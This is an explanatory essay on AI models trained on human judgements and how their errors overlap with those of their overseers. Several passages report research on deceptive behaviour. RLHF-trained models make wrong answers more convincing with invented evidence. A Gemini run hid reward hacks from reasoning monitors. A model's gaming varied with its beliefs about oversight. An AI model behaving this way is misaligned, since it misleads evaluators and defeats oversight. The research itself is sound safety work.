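Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain the theoretical worry with a story about a vault. An AI protects a diamond by operating machinery that is too complicated for people to follow. Its prediction model predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI picks actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions protect the diamond, but others tamper with the camera so that the diamond only appears to be there. The prediction model must represent the tampering somehow, or it could not predict the misleading video. The researchers therefore ask how to train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault.

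The obvious method is to have people answer such questions in situations they understand, and train the reporter to give the same answers. But two different reporters would do well in that training. The "direct translator" bases its answer on what the prediction model has computed about the vault. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would say after watching the video. Their answers match whenever the person is right. If a thief has taken the diamond and nobody could tell from the video, the translator answers that it is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe.

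Both reporters fit the training data perfectly if people's answers contain no mistakes, but even one mistake makes the simulator fit better, because it repeats the mistake. An agreement threshold can reject a perfect AI at the end of a trial, as in the refund example, but training on the operator's decisions pushes the model towards repeating the operator's mistakes before the trial begins.

This argument shows which reporter fits the data best, but training doesn't always find the best fit. Christiano and colleagues consider it plausible that, for a model that already understands the vault, translating that understanding might be easier than simulating a person. This could outweigh some human mistakes, but perhaps only a very small number. They estimate that if 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, it could tolerate only an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. In the popular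 test datasets described earlier, at least 3.3% of labels are wrong, which is hundreds of times higher.

Christiano and colleagues also suggest ways to make training more forgiving. For example, developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is clearly better, and could train a second AI to point out how that person might be mistaken. This would stop arbitrary human choices from favouring the simulator, but it would not help with mistakes that people make confidently and stand by after hearing the objections.

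Rewarding some general property of honest answers is hard too. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's follow-up to its original report, discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. Its counterexample is a reporter that still simulates the person, but uses the prediction model's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations the person would consider possible. Its answers would vary a great deal without revealing anything the person didn't know.

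### The weak-to-strong experiments

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI tested whether real models learn the task or learn to imitate their teacher, using a small model in place of the fallible person. They trained this supervisor on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels and tested it against the correct answers. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers to see what it could have achieved. That copy's accuracy is called the ceiling.

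Their main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

In one experiment the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier that labelled 56.6% of test images correctly. A much better vision model reached 74.9% when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels. The model trained on AlexNet's labels therefore beat its supervisor by 7.6 of a possible 18.3 percentage points, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of about 42%.

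Burns and colleagues also measured student-supervisor agreement, the share of test examples on which the two give the same answer. This is the agreement rate, with the supervisor in the operator's role. A student must sometimes disagree with its supervisor to be more accurate, because at 100% agreement the two are equally accurate and the PGR is zero.

Whether disagreement is an improvement depends on where it happens. Let $h$ be the supervisor's error rate, $a_r$ the agreement on examples the supervisor gets right, and $a_w$ the agreement on examples it gets wrong. For yes-or-no questions,

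$$\text{agreement} = (1-h)\,a_r + h\,a_w$$

$$\text{student's accuracy} = (1-h)\,a_r + h\,(1-a_w)$$

Suppose the supervisor is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions. One student agrees with the supervisor on 68 of those 70 and on 25 of the other 30, so its agreement rate is 93%, but it is right on only 73 questions. Another student agrees on 63 of the 70 and on 10 of the 30, so its agreement rate is 73%, but it is right on 83. A company that chose the student with the higher agreement rate would get the less accurate one.

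Burns and colleagues ran the experiment on 22 language-understanding datasets, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The models all came from the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took millions of times as much computing power as training the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | A term that rewards the student's confidence in its own answers |
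| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size | Training a chain of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before |
| Preferred chatbot replies | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the replies themselves, without the preferences |

Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting, which is strong evidence that a model can become better than the person whose decisions it was trained on. A large model has already learned a lot about language and the world, so the labels may mainly show it which task to do. But most of the gap usually remained, and the results were worst on chatbot preferences, the task most like predicting an operator's approval.

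The students also repeated many of their supervisors' mistakes. With ordinary training, a student's agreement with its supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is possible only if the student gives some of the same wrong answers.

Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, even though a larger model has more capacity to memorise them. Burns and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that it may be hard for models to reproduce the errors of smaller models.

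To reduce copying further, they added a term to the training called a "confidence loss". Ordinary training penalises the student whenever it departs from the supervisor's label, but this term reinforces the student's own confident predictions, including those that contradict the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Agreement with the supervisor fell, mainly because the students repeated fewer of its mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, agreement fell below the student's accuracy, which by the formulas above means that the student repeated fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes.

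The confidence loss works when the student's confident answers are better than the labels. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training, and on some datasets it made no difference or made results worse. A company that used it on an AI less capable than the operator could reinforce the AI's own errors. The company can't tell from the operator's labels which of the two is more capable, so someone has to check some answers independently before choosing this method.

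### How training can turn learning into copying

When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen every training example once. It learned the task early, then increasingly learned the supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, stopping when the student was most accurate would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end.

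A developer without correct answers can't identify the best time to stop training. The natural substitute for those answers is the supervisor's held-out labels, with training stopped when the student agrees with them most. When Burns and colleagues tried this, the version of the model they selected had a PGR 10 points lower than the version they selected using correct answers.

How much a student copies its supervisor also depends on the kind of mistakes in its training labels. The researchers showed this with simple classifiers on a set of science questions. When they built the student so that it could reproduce its supervisor perfectly, it was hardly more accurate than the supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right. When they instead trained the student on labels with the same number of mistakes, introduced by flipping labels at random, it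 became much more accurate than its labels, because random mistakes contain no pattern to learn.

They then combined the two, adding random mistakes to the labels of a supervisor that the student could imitate. The student ended up about as accurate as the supervisor's original labels, having filtered out the random mistakes but kept the systematic errors.

An AI that learns from a clerk's records will probably also leave out the slips and keep the systematic errors, such as approving airport taxis. It may therefore decide as the clerk would on a good day, making no slips but still unaware of the missed memo. It would disagree with the clerk mainly on slips, where a reviewer would usually side with the AI. Those reviews would look like evidence of good judgement, even though the AI would still wrongly approve the taxis.

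Errors can also be easy to learn when they follow a simple shortcut. In another test, Burns and colleagues flipped the labels of the longest examples in each dataset, keeping the overall error rate the same as the real supervisor's. Students began to copy these errors much sooner than they copied the real supervisor's mistakes. An operator who skims long claims and approves them could teach an AI to approve long claims too. Annotators who pass a summary because most of its sentences are right, as Zhang and colleagues suspect some do, could also teach an AI their shortcut.

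A company might try to avoid training on its operators' mistakes by using only easy cases, where the operators are reliable. Christiano and colleagues start from a similar strategy, hoping that a reporter, a model trained to answer questions about what another model knows, will answer hard questions truthfully after training on easy ones. When Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions, the models improved on puzzles in general, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before the training, or slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well overall. The company would therefore still need to test its AI on hard cases.

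The weak-to-strong results might be too optimistic about human teachers for two reasons. First, large language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they may predict people's mistakes much better than a small model's. Burns and colleagues think this could make imitation a more serious problem with human supervisors, and it could even reverse the finding that larger students copy less. Second, the students may have seen similar questions with correct human answers in their earlier training, which would make the right answers easier to recover. The image experiment partly addresses the second concern, because the student had never seen image labels before AlexNet's, but it doesn't address the first, because those labels also came from a model rather than a person.

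### Training on approval

A model trained to match people's labels is at least limited to answers that a person gave. If developers instead reward the model for answers that people approve of, it can find answers that no person would have written but that people accept. Developers train many chatbots this way, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's judgements of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those judgements, and then adjust the first model so that its outputs get high scores from the second.

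*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how this training affects the people who check the outputs, using two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed every test in a large set.

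For the questions, the researchers tried two rewards, one from a model of people's judgements on the same kind of task and the other from a model of general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to train a model of them, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests available. They based this on a pilot in which people who checked programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests. Passing the two tests correlated more strongly with people's verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49). Two people's verdicts on the same program had a correlation of 0.63.

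They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after the training, without telling them which were which. The readers had three minutes per question, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval rate (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after |
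|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements on the same task | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions can't explain the rise in approval there.

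These figures also show roughly where the extra approvals went. Approving one more wrong output raises both the approval rate and the evaluators' error rate, while approving one more right output raises the approval rate but lowers the error rate. For programs, both rates rose by about 14 points, so if accuracy stayed exactly the same, practically all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. With the first reward for questions, the same calculation gives about 11 more wrong answers approved per hundred and about five fewer right ones.

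Carelessness alone doesn't explain why the evaluators made more errors. They used all the available time on the questions. After the model was trained, they spent slightly longer on its programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward used in training, so the increase wasn't limited to a few gullible people.

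Training had changed the outputs in ways that made mistakes harder to notice. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might start by supporting one option and end by supporting the other. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and included invented evidence that people found convincing. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the real tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. But the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote, while the original model's failed the first one. The trained models' wrong programs were also less readable, which made evaluators rely more on tests.

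Wen and colleagues also ran a version that rewarded true correctness. Accuracy improved, and when the model was wrong, it misled evaluators far less often. So the problem probably came from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The size of the effect may not carry over to other settings. The models had about seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, and the evaluators worked under time pressure on tasks they found very hard. Before the training, the evaluators were already wrong on 31% to 43% of outputs. An operator who errs on 3% of routine cases leaves a model far fewer errors to exploit. But on hard cases, operators can err about as often as these evaluators, as the pathologists did on atypia, and a model trained on approval has the most to gain from those cases.

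This matters for any rule that promotes an agent for earning more approval. If a company trains an agent on the operator's approvals, the agent's approval rate no longer independently measures its work, because the training aimed to raise that rate. A 14-point rise would take an agent's approval rate from 80% to 94%, above the 90% that Baqar and colleagues require before it acts alone. In the programming experiment, a rise of that size came with almost no improvement in accuracy. Weber and Taneja's condition that the correction rate must be falling has the same weakness if the agent learns from the corrections.

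It also complicates the suggestion by Christiano and colleagues that developers penalise only the answers people confidently reject. On the questions, training increased the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved with 100% confidence. On the programs, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because the students knew the problems were hard. An operator's stated confidence would therefore have given some warning of errors in the programs, but little warning of wrong answers to the questions.

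### Penalties for visible shortcuts

Developers can also penalise behaviour they dislike, and an example from Google shows how a model can respond by hiding it. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other models read that reasoning to look for problems such as reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut to a high score without doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

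Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the fullest figures. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

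Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have concluded that it had largely stopped using hacks. But if the features of its solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, the model used about four times as many hacks that its reasoning didn't mention at the end as at the start ($1.26 \times 36.4 / 11.2 \approx 4.1$).

Google compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty could not depend on the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that second run, which is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in the first. It is weaker evidence that the pressure caused the rise in hacking, since models often learn to exploit their rewards anyway. The first run was small, was not designed as an experiment, and was not part of any model that Google released. Dragan and Popa give it as an example of why Google avoids penalising what a model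 writes in its reasoning.

An operator can create the same pressure without meaning to. Suppose an agent sometimes proposes a refund without checking the order history, and says so in its notes. The operator rejects those proposals, and the company trains the agent on the rejections. The agent could learn to check the history, or it could learn to leave the admission out. Its approval rate would rise either way. To tell the difference, the company would have to look at records of which files the agent opened, because the training would also have shaped what the agent writes in its notes.

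There is also some evidence that recent models adjust their behaviour to whoever is checking it. The Alignment Forum post *why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability causally influence whether it games a task. This finding concerns behaviour during use and doesn't show that training on approval caused that behaviour. But it is a reason to be cautious about approval rates, since granting autonomy removes the oversight under which the agent earned them.

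### Measuring how much an AI imitates

Students in the weak-to-strong experiments usually outperformed their supervisors but still copied some of their mistakes, so a company can't know without testing how closely its AI copies the operator. It can measure this by running the AI on past cases that weren't used in training and in which an independent review has found the operator's mistakes. The share of those mistakes that the AI repeats is $a_w$ in the formulas above.

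Suppose a review of 1,000 refund requests finds that the operator got 100 wrong, and an AI agrees with the operator on 950 of the 1,000. If the AI repeats 80 of the operator's 100 mistakes, it makes 110 errors by the earlier formula for yes-or-no decisions. If it repeats only 55, it makes 60. The agreement rate is 95% either way, but the AI makes slightly more errors than the operator in the first case and far fewer in the second.

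A repeated mistake may still be one that the AI would have made anyway, as with the receipts from Toronto. To check, the company could give the same underlying model the written refund policy instead of the operator's past decisions, and test it on the same 100 requests that the operator got wrong. If that version repeats 20 of the mistakes and the version trained on the operator's decisions repeats 80, the training data probably account for most of the difference. The company could then correct the records or train on the policy instead. If both versions repeat 80, correcting the records would probably change little, and the company would have to find out why the operator and the model make the same mistakes.

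## Whether people and models make the same mistakes

An AI and an operator can make the same mistakes even if the AI never learned from the operator's decisions. How often this happens affects whether a company should keep the operator as a check on the AI, because operators can't catch mistakes they would make themselves. Software engineers faced this problem decades ago, when they hoped that if one program failed, others written separately would still work.

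### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In multi-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs every version and takes the majority answer. This makes a system much more reliable if the versions fail on different inputs. Some supporters also proposed testing two versions against each other without an answer key, treating every matching output as correct. A company makes the same inference when it grants an AI autonomy because its answers match its operator's.

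In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing it with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar data, check 15 mostly geometric conditions, and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Programs that passed 200 random tests then ran on the same million random inputs. Knight and Leveson compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

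Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on only about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

Some pairs of programs shared far more failures than others. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs. One California program failed on all 323 of those, although it failed on fewer than one input in 1,000 overall. If the two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same input. Other pairs from the two universities had no failures in common.

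About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, more than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at one of them is 180°, not only when it is 0°. They suggest that ordinary testing may catch unusual faults and miss the common ones.

Suppose a company reviews every disagreement between an AI and its operator, and corrects the AI whenever it was wrong. The AI would become more accurate, but a growing proportion of its remaining errors would be ones the operator also makes. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* analyses this trade-off for programs, which become more reliable with debugging but may become less diverse.

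The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. About 80% of the failures happened while every other program was right, although one poor program accounts for most of those.

### Why independent work produces shared errors

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how people who never communicate can fail together. For each input $x$, let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. Two programmers chosen at random both fail on that input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is

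$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

The squared average is the rate of shared mistakes we would expect if people and models erred independently, and the variance is the excess over that rate. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is almost never true.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails on 26% of tosses instead of 25%. The effect is much larger when a few cases are very hard. In the earlier refund example, two people each got half of the 20 hard requests wrong and none of the 80 easy ones, for an average error rate of 10%. If their errors were independent across all requests, they would share about one error per hundred, but the variance in difficulty raises the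 expected number to five.

Redundancy still helps when some inputs are harder than others, but less than it would if programs failed independently. In one invented example, an average program fails on two in 10,000 inputs, and a vote among five programs cuts the failure rate about a hundredfold. Getting below one failure in a billion would take five programs if they failed independently, but seventeen with realistic variation in difficulty. If more than half of programmers would get a particular input wrong, adding programs to the vote makes the system more likely to fail on that input.

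An operator and an AI may find different cases hard. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, adapts the theory to pairs like this, such as a model that writes code and a reviewer who checks it. Let $h(x)$ be the chance that the operator gets case $x$ wrong and $e(x)$ the chance that the AI does. If nothing else links their errors, the rate of shared errors is

$$s = E[h(x)]\,E[e(x)] + \text{Cov}(h(x), e(x))$$

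The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both. It is negative if the cases people find hard tend to be easy for the AI, and then both are wrong on the same case less often than independent judges would be. Independence is therefore a property of a pair, as Ghanem stresses, and a reviewer may be independent of one model but not of another. The only way to find out is to give both the same cases and check their answers.

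### Physicians and models on the same cases

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, made such a comparison with 2,133 written descriptions of patients. Physicians had supplied about 40,000 sets of possible diagnoses through an online platform, and the researchers gave the same descriptions to five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They judged the physicians' and models' answers against the case authors' diagnoses, which an expert panel had vetted.

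An individual physician listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of cases. The models left it out of their five suggestions in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. When a model missed the diagnosis, a physician still listed it 30% to 38% of the time. Zöller and colleagues rightly present this as evidence that people can make up for a model's errors, but physicians also did considerably worse on the cases the models missed than they did overall.

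Their percentages are enough to calculate how often both sides missed the diagnosis, and how often both would have missed it if their errors were independent.

| Pair | People missed it | Model missed it | Both, if independent | Both, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One physician and the best model | 49% | 34% | 17% | about 24% |
| One physician and the weakest model | 49% | 54% | 26% | about 34% |
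| Five physicians and the best model | 22% | 34% | 7% | about 15% |
| Five physicians and the weakest model | 22% | 54% | 12% | about 19% |

One physician and the best model missed the same cases about 1.4 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. For a group of five physicians and the same model, the ratio was about 2. Pooling five opinions removes many individual slips and gaps in knowledge, so the cases the group still misses are more often hard for everybody. The group shares fewer errors with the model in total than a single physician does, but the model also makes a larger fraction of the group's errors.

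People and models differed in what they got wrong. When a physician and a model both put a wrong diagnosis first, they chose the same one less often than two models did. Combining their answers worked because the correct diagnosis got votes from both, while the wrong votes were spread across different diagnoses. Adding a single physician improved every model's results, even though most of the models were better than the average physician.

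That advantage depends on having many possible answers. The medical vocabulary in the study has more than 83,000 entries for disorders, so two wrong diagnoses will often differ, which alerts somebody to a problem. When an operator can only approve or reject an action, the operator and the model will always agree if both are wrong, so comparing their answers won't reveal the mistake.

The platform's editors may also have preferred instructive cases to routine ones. Physicians could enter a single diagnosis, while the models always gave five. Today's models are far more capable than those in the study and probably miss fewer diagnoses, but we can't tell from this data whether physicians also miss the ones these models still miss.

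### Radiologists and AI on the same mammograms

Breast screening is a test case where the decision is closer to yes or no. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, studied 729 cancers from an Australian programme in which two radiologists read each mammogram independently. Every patient had an earlier mammogram that both radiologists had reported as normal. Experienced radiologists reviewed those earlier mammograms and judged that the original readers had missed a visible cancer in about a quarter of them.

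The better of two AI models failed to detect 17% of the cancers in this missed group and 10.5% of the others. The second model failed to detect 20% and 13%. Both models also did worse on cancers whose position two radiologists had marked less consistently. The better model found 95.5% of the cancers they had marked in almost exactly the same place, but 90.8% of those where their markings matched least. Cancers that were hard for radiologists were therefore somewhat harder for the AI models too.

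Jiang and colleagues emphasise that the models still found about 80% of the missed cancers, and conclude that AI could catch many cancers that two radiologists overlook. But the models also found nearly 90% of the cancers that the experts could not see on the earlier images even with hindsight, which is hard to believe if the models were reading the same images. They may have been reading the later mammograms, on which the cancers were diagnosed. If so, the 80% would not show that AI could have found the missed cancers earlier.

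Other work suggests that AI and radiologists tend to miss different kinds of cancer. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025), the cancers that a commercial AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that human readers missed. But the study examined only 26 cancers, all chosen because the AI and at least one reader disagreed. That excluded any cancer that the AI and all the readers missed, so the study can't show how much AI and human errors overlap.

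A screening programme needs to know whether a person and an AI make a better pair than two people. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* compared the two arrangements using 275,900 past mammograms. Replacing one of the two human readers with an AI was at least non-inferior, meaning no worse by more than a margin set in advance, and reduced the human workload by 30% to 44.8%. Radiologists also make some of the same mistakes as each other, so an AI can share some of their mistakes and still be as useful as a second radiologist.

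### Measuring how alike two judges' errors are

Comparing error overlap across studies requires a measure that allows for accuracy, because two accurate judges will usually both be right. Researchers who compared image classifiers with people introduced one in 2020, called error consistency. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of items on which two judges are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected from their accuracies alone, then

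$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

This is the formula for Cohen's kappa, applied to whether each judge is right rather than to their answers. For one physician and the best model in the study by Zöller and colleagues, $k$ is about 0.3, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same cases.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2021 follow-up on vision models found an early trend for models trained on more data to make mistakes more like people's. A model could therefore share more of an operator's errors without seeing that operator's decisions.

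### When the overseer is also a model

Goel and colleagues developed Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) for cases where one model checks another. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, whereas error consistency counts them as a match. CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it distinguishes a model that puts an answer barely ahead of the others from one that gives it all the probability.

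Let $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ be the probabilities that two models give to option $o$. Their observed agreement on a question is the chance that they would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities:

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \text{average over questions of } \sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

For questions with $n$ options, the agreement expected by chance is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1\bar{p}_2 + \frac{(1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)}{n-1}$$

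where $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. CAPA then combines the two in the same way as error consistency. Suppose two models are always certain of their answers and are each right on 80% of four-option questions. They would agree on about 65% by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, their CAPA score is about 0.28. Calculating it requires an answer key, since chance agreement depends on accuracy.

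Goel and colleagues first used the measure to study models as judges. Nine models marked other models' written answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%). An AI overseer can therefore approve more of a model's work because the two make similar mistakes.

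The researchers then sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This is worrying because people are likely to rely more on AI overseers as models improve and their errors become harder to spot.

The trend has several possible explanations. CAPA assumes that independent models would spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options, so a single tempting wrong option will raise the score of any two models, even if they have nothing else in common. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain the trend. If two models both give a correct answer that the key marks as wrong, they appear to share an error, and such cases make up a larger share of the apparent errors as models improve. Goel and colleagues checked whether harder questions explained the trend and found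 only a slight effect, but their evidence is correlational and covers only multiple-choice questions.

Later studies using other methods have also found substantial overlap, including the tests of judging panels by Kohli and by Hossain and colleagues described earlier. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. Agents built on 23 models wrote programs in three languages, and 48 programs passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

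Most of the failures came from two of the 15 conditions, which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the language or the agent system did not remove the problem. There were 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both programs failed at least once. In 81 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

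People and models seem to have gone wrong on some of the same parts of the task. Four of the programmers in 1986 compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. In 2026, some programs written by a Gemini model compared the complementary angle instead. Both shortcuts work in exact arithmetic but can fail in borderline cases under the limited-precision comparison the task required. Knight and Leveson blamed the programmers' grasp of numerical analysis, while Ron and colleagues blame ambiguous wording in the specification. If the wording is at fault, rewriting the specification would help more than replacing the person or the model.

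Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for majority votes among three programs. About 68% of the trios never failed, and the rest failed on roughly 416 inputs each. Voting corrected mistakes made by only one program in a trio, but not those shared by at least two.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found more modest gains across 224 programming problems and twelve models. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, that proportion was below 30%. Using different models therefore helps, but does not make their errors independent.

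Two models can make fewer mistakes in common even as their mistakes become more similar. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of cases and make the same mistake on 8%, while their successors are each wrong on 5% and make the same mistake on 4%. The successors share half as many mistakes, so using them is safer. But each can catch only a fifth of the other's mistakes, down from three-fifths, so checking one against the other adds less.

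### The paired-error audit

A company can directly measure whether its operator and its AI make the same mistakes. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals do this before they start using a language model. Clinicians record a diagnosis and a plan for each case before they see the model's answer. A fixed version of the model gets the same information, and reviewers compare both answers with a reference standard chosen in advance.

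Their invented example has 1,000 cases, which divide as follows.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 84.5% | 6.0% |
| Clinician wrong | 8.0% | 1.5% |

The clinicians are wrong on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on $0.095 \times 0.075$, or 0.71%, of cases. In the audit, they are both wrong on 1.5%, which is 2.1 times as many. This rate comes from only 15 cases, but its 95% confidence interval of 0.9% to 2.5% excludes 0.71%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

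If this were a yes-or-no decision, the clinicians and the model would agree on 86% of cases, including the 1.5% that both got wrong.

Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital decide beforehand how much overlap it will accept between a clinician's errors and a model's, for example no more than 1.2 times the rate that independence predicts. Showing that a pair meets this limit is very hard. In 1,000 cases, a clinician and a model with independent errors would share about seven. The limit would be between eight and nine, but the hospital would have to find no more than two to be confident that the true rate was below it. An independent pair would therefore pass only 3% of the time. With 20,000 cases, it would pass 60% of the time, but few hospitals could have experts settle that many.

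In the example, clinicians were right on 60 of the 75 cases that the model got wrong, or 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 87%. So 1,000 cases are too few to show that the errors are independent, but they are enough to show the hospital that unaided clinicians would be right on most of the cases the model gets wrong.

That second figure is also a better guide to the value of human review. In the study by Zöller and colleagues, the best model and an individual physician shared 1.4 times as many misses as they would have if their errors were independent, which looks better than 2.1. But the physician listed the right diagnosis in only about 30% of the cases the model missed. The ratio is lower partly because errors were so common in that study that the overlap had less room to exceed chance. A hospital that judged pairs by the ratio alone could reject the more useful pair.

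The result applies only to the model version and mix of cases in the audit. Amoei and colleagues warn that a model can become more accurate on average but complement clinicians less well, if its remaining errors shift towards cases that clinicians also get wrong. They recommend another audit after any significant update. To their knowledge, nobody has yet published such an audit of unaided clinicians and a fixed language model on a deploying site's own cases. Hospitals that rely on clinicians to catch a model's mistakes therefore lack published evidence of this kind.

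### How much human review adds

There are good reasons to expect people and models to fail differently. Physicians make more mistakes when exhausted, and they give too much weight to diagnoses they have seen recently. Models invent facts, and their answers can change when somebody rearranges the same clinical information. But Amoei and colleagues point out that different weaknesses can still lead to errors on the same ambiguous case. Models trained on human writing may also have picked up some of the habits that mislead people.

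The evidence supports using people to check models, but not assuming that people's errors are independent of the models' errors. In the study of clinical cases, physicians supplied many diagnoses that the models had missed, though fewer than the physicians' overall accuracy would suggest. If a company estimates how many errors both its operator and its AI will miss by multiplying their error rates, its estimate will therefore probably be too low. In the audit example, the company would expect seven such errors per 1,000 cases, but there would be 15.

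An AI that learned from the operator's own decisions is likely to share more of the operator's mistakes, so an AI trained on a company's records could be a worse partner for its operator than the models in the study by Zöller and colleagues were for the physicians. An operator who sees the AI's answer before deciding may also catch fewer errors than these comparisons of separate judgements suggest.

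Tests with planted mistakes can miss this problem. An operator might catch 90% of errors that a colleague invented but only 70% of the AI's own, because the AI makes mistakes in areas where the operator is also weak. Ghanem proposes dividing a reviewer's miss rate on the model's own errors by their miss rate on errors from an independent source. In this example, the result would be 30% divided by 10%, or three. A company that tested only with planted errors would think its operator missed 10% of the AI's mistakes when the true figure was 30%.

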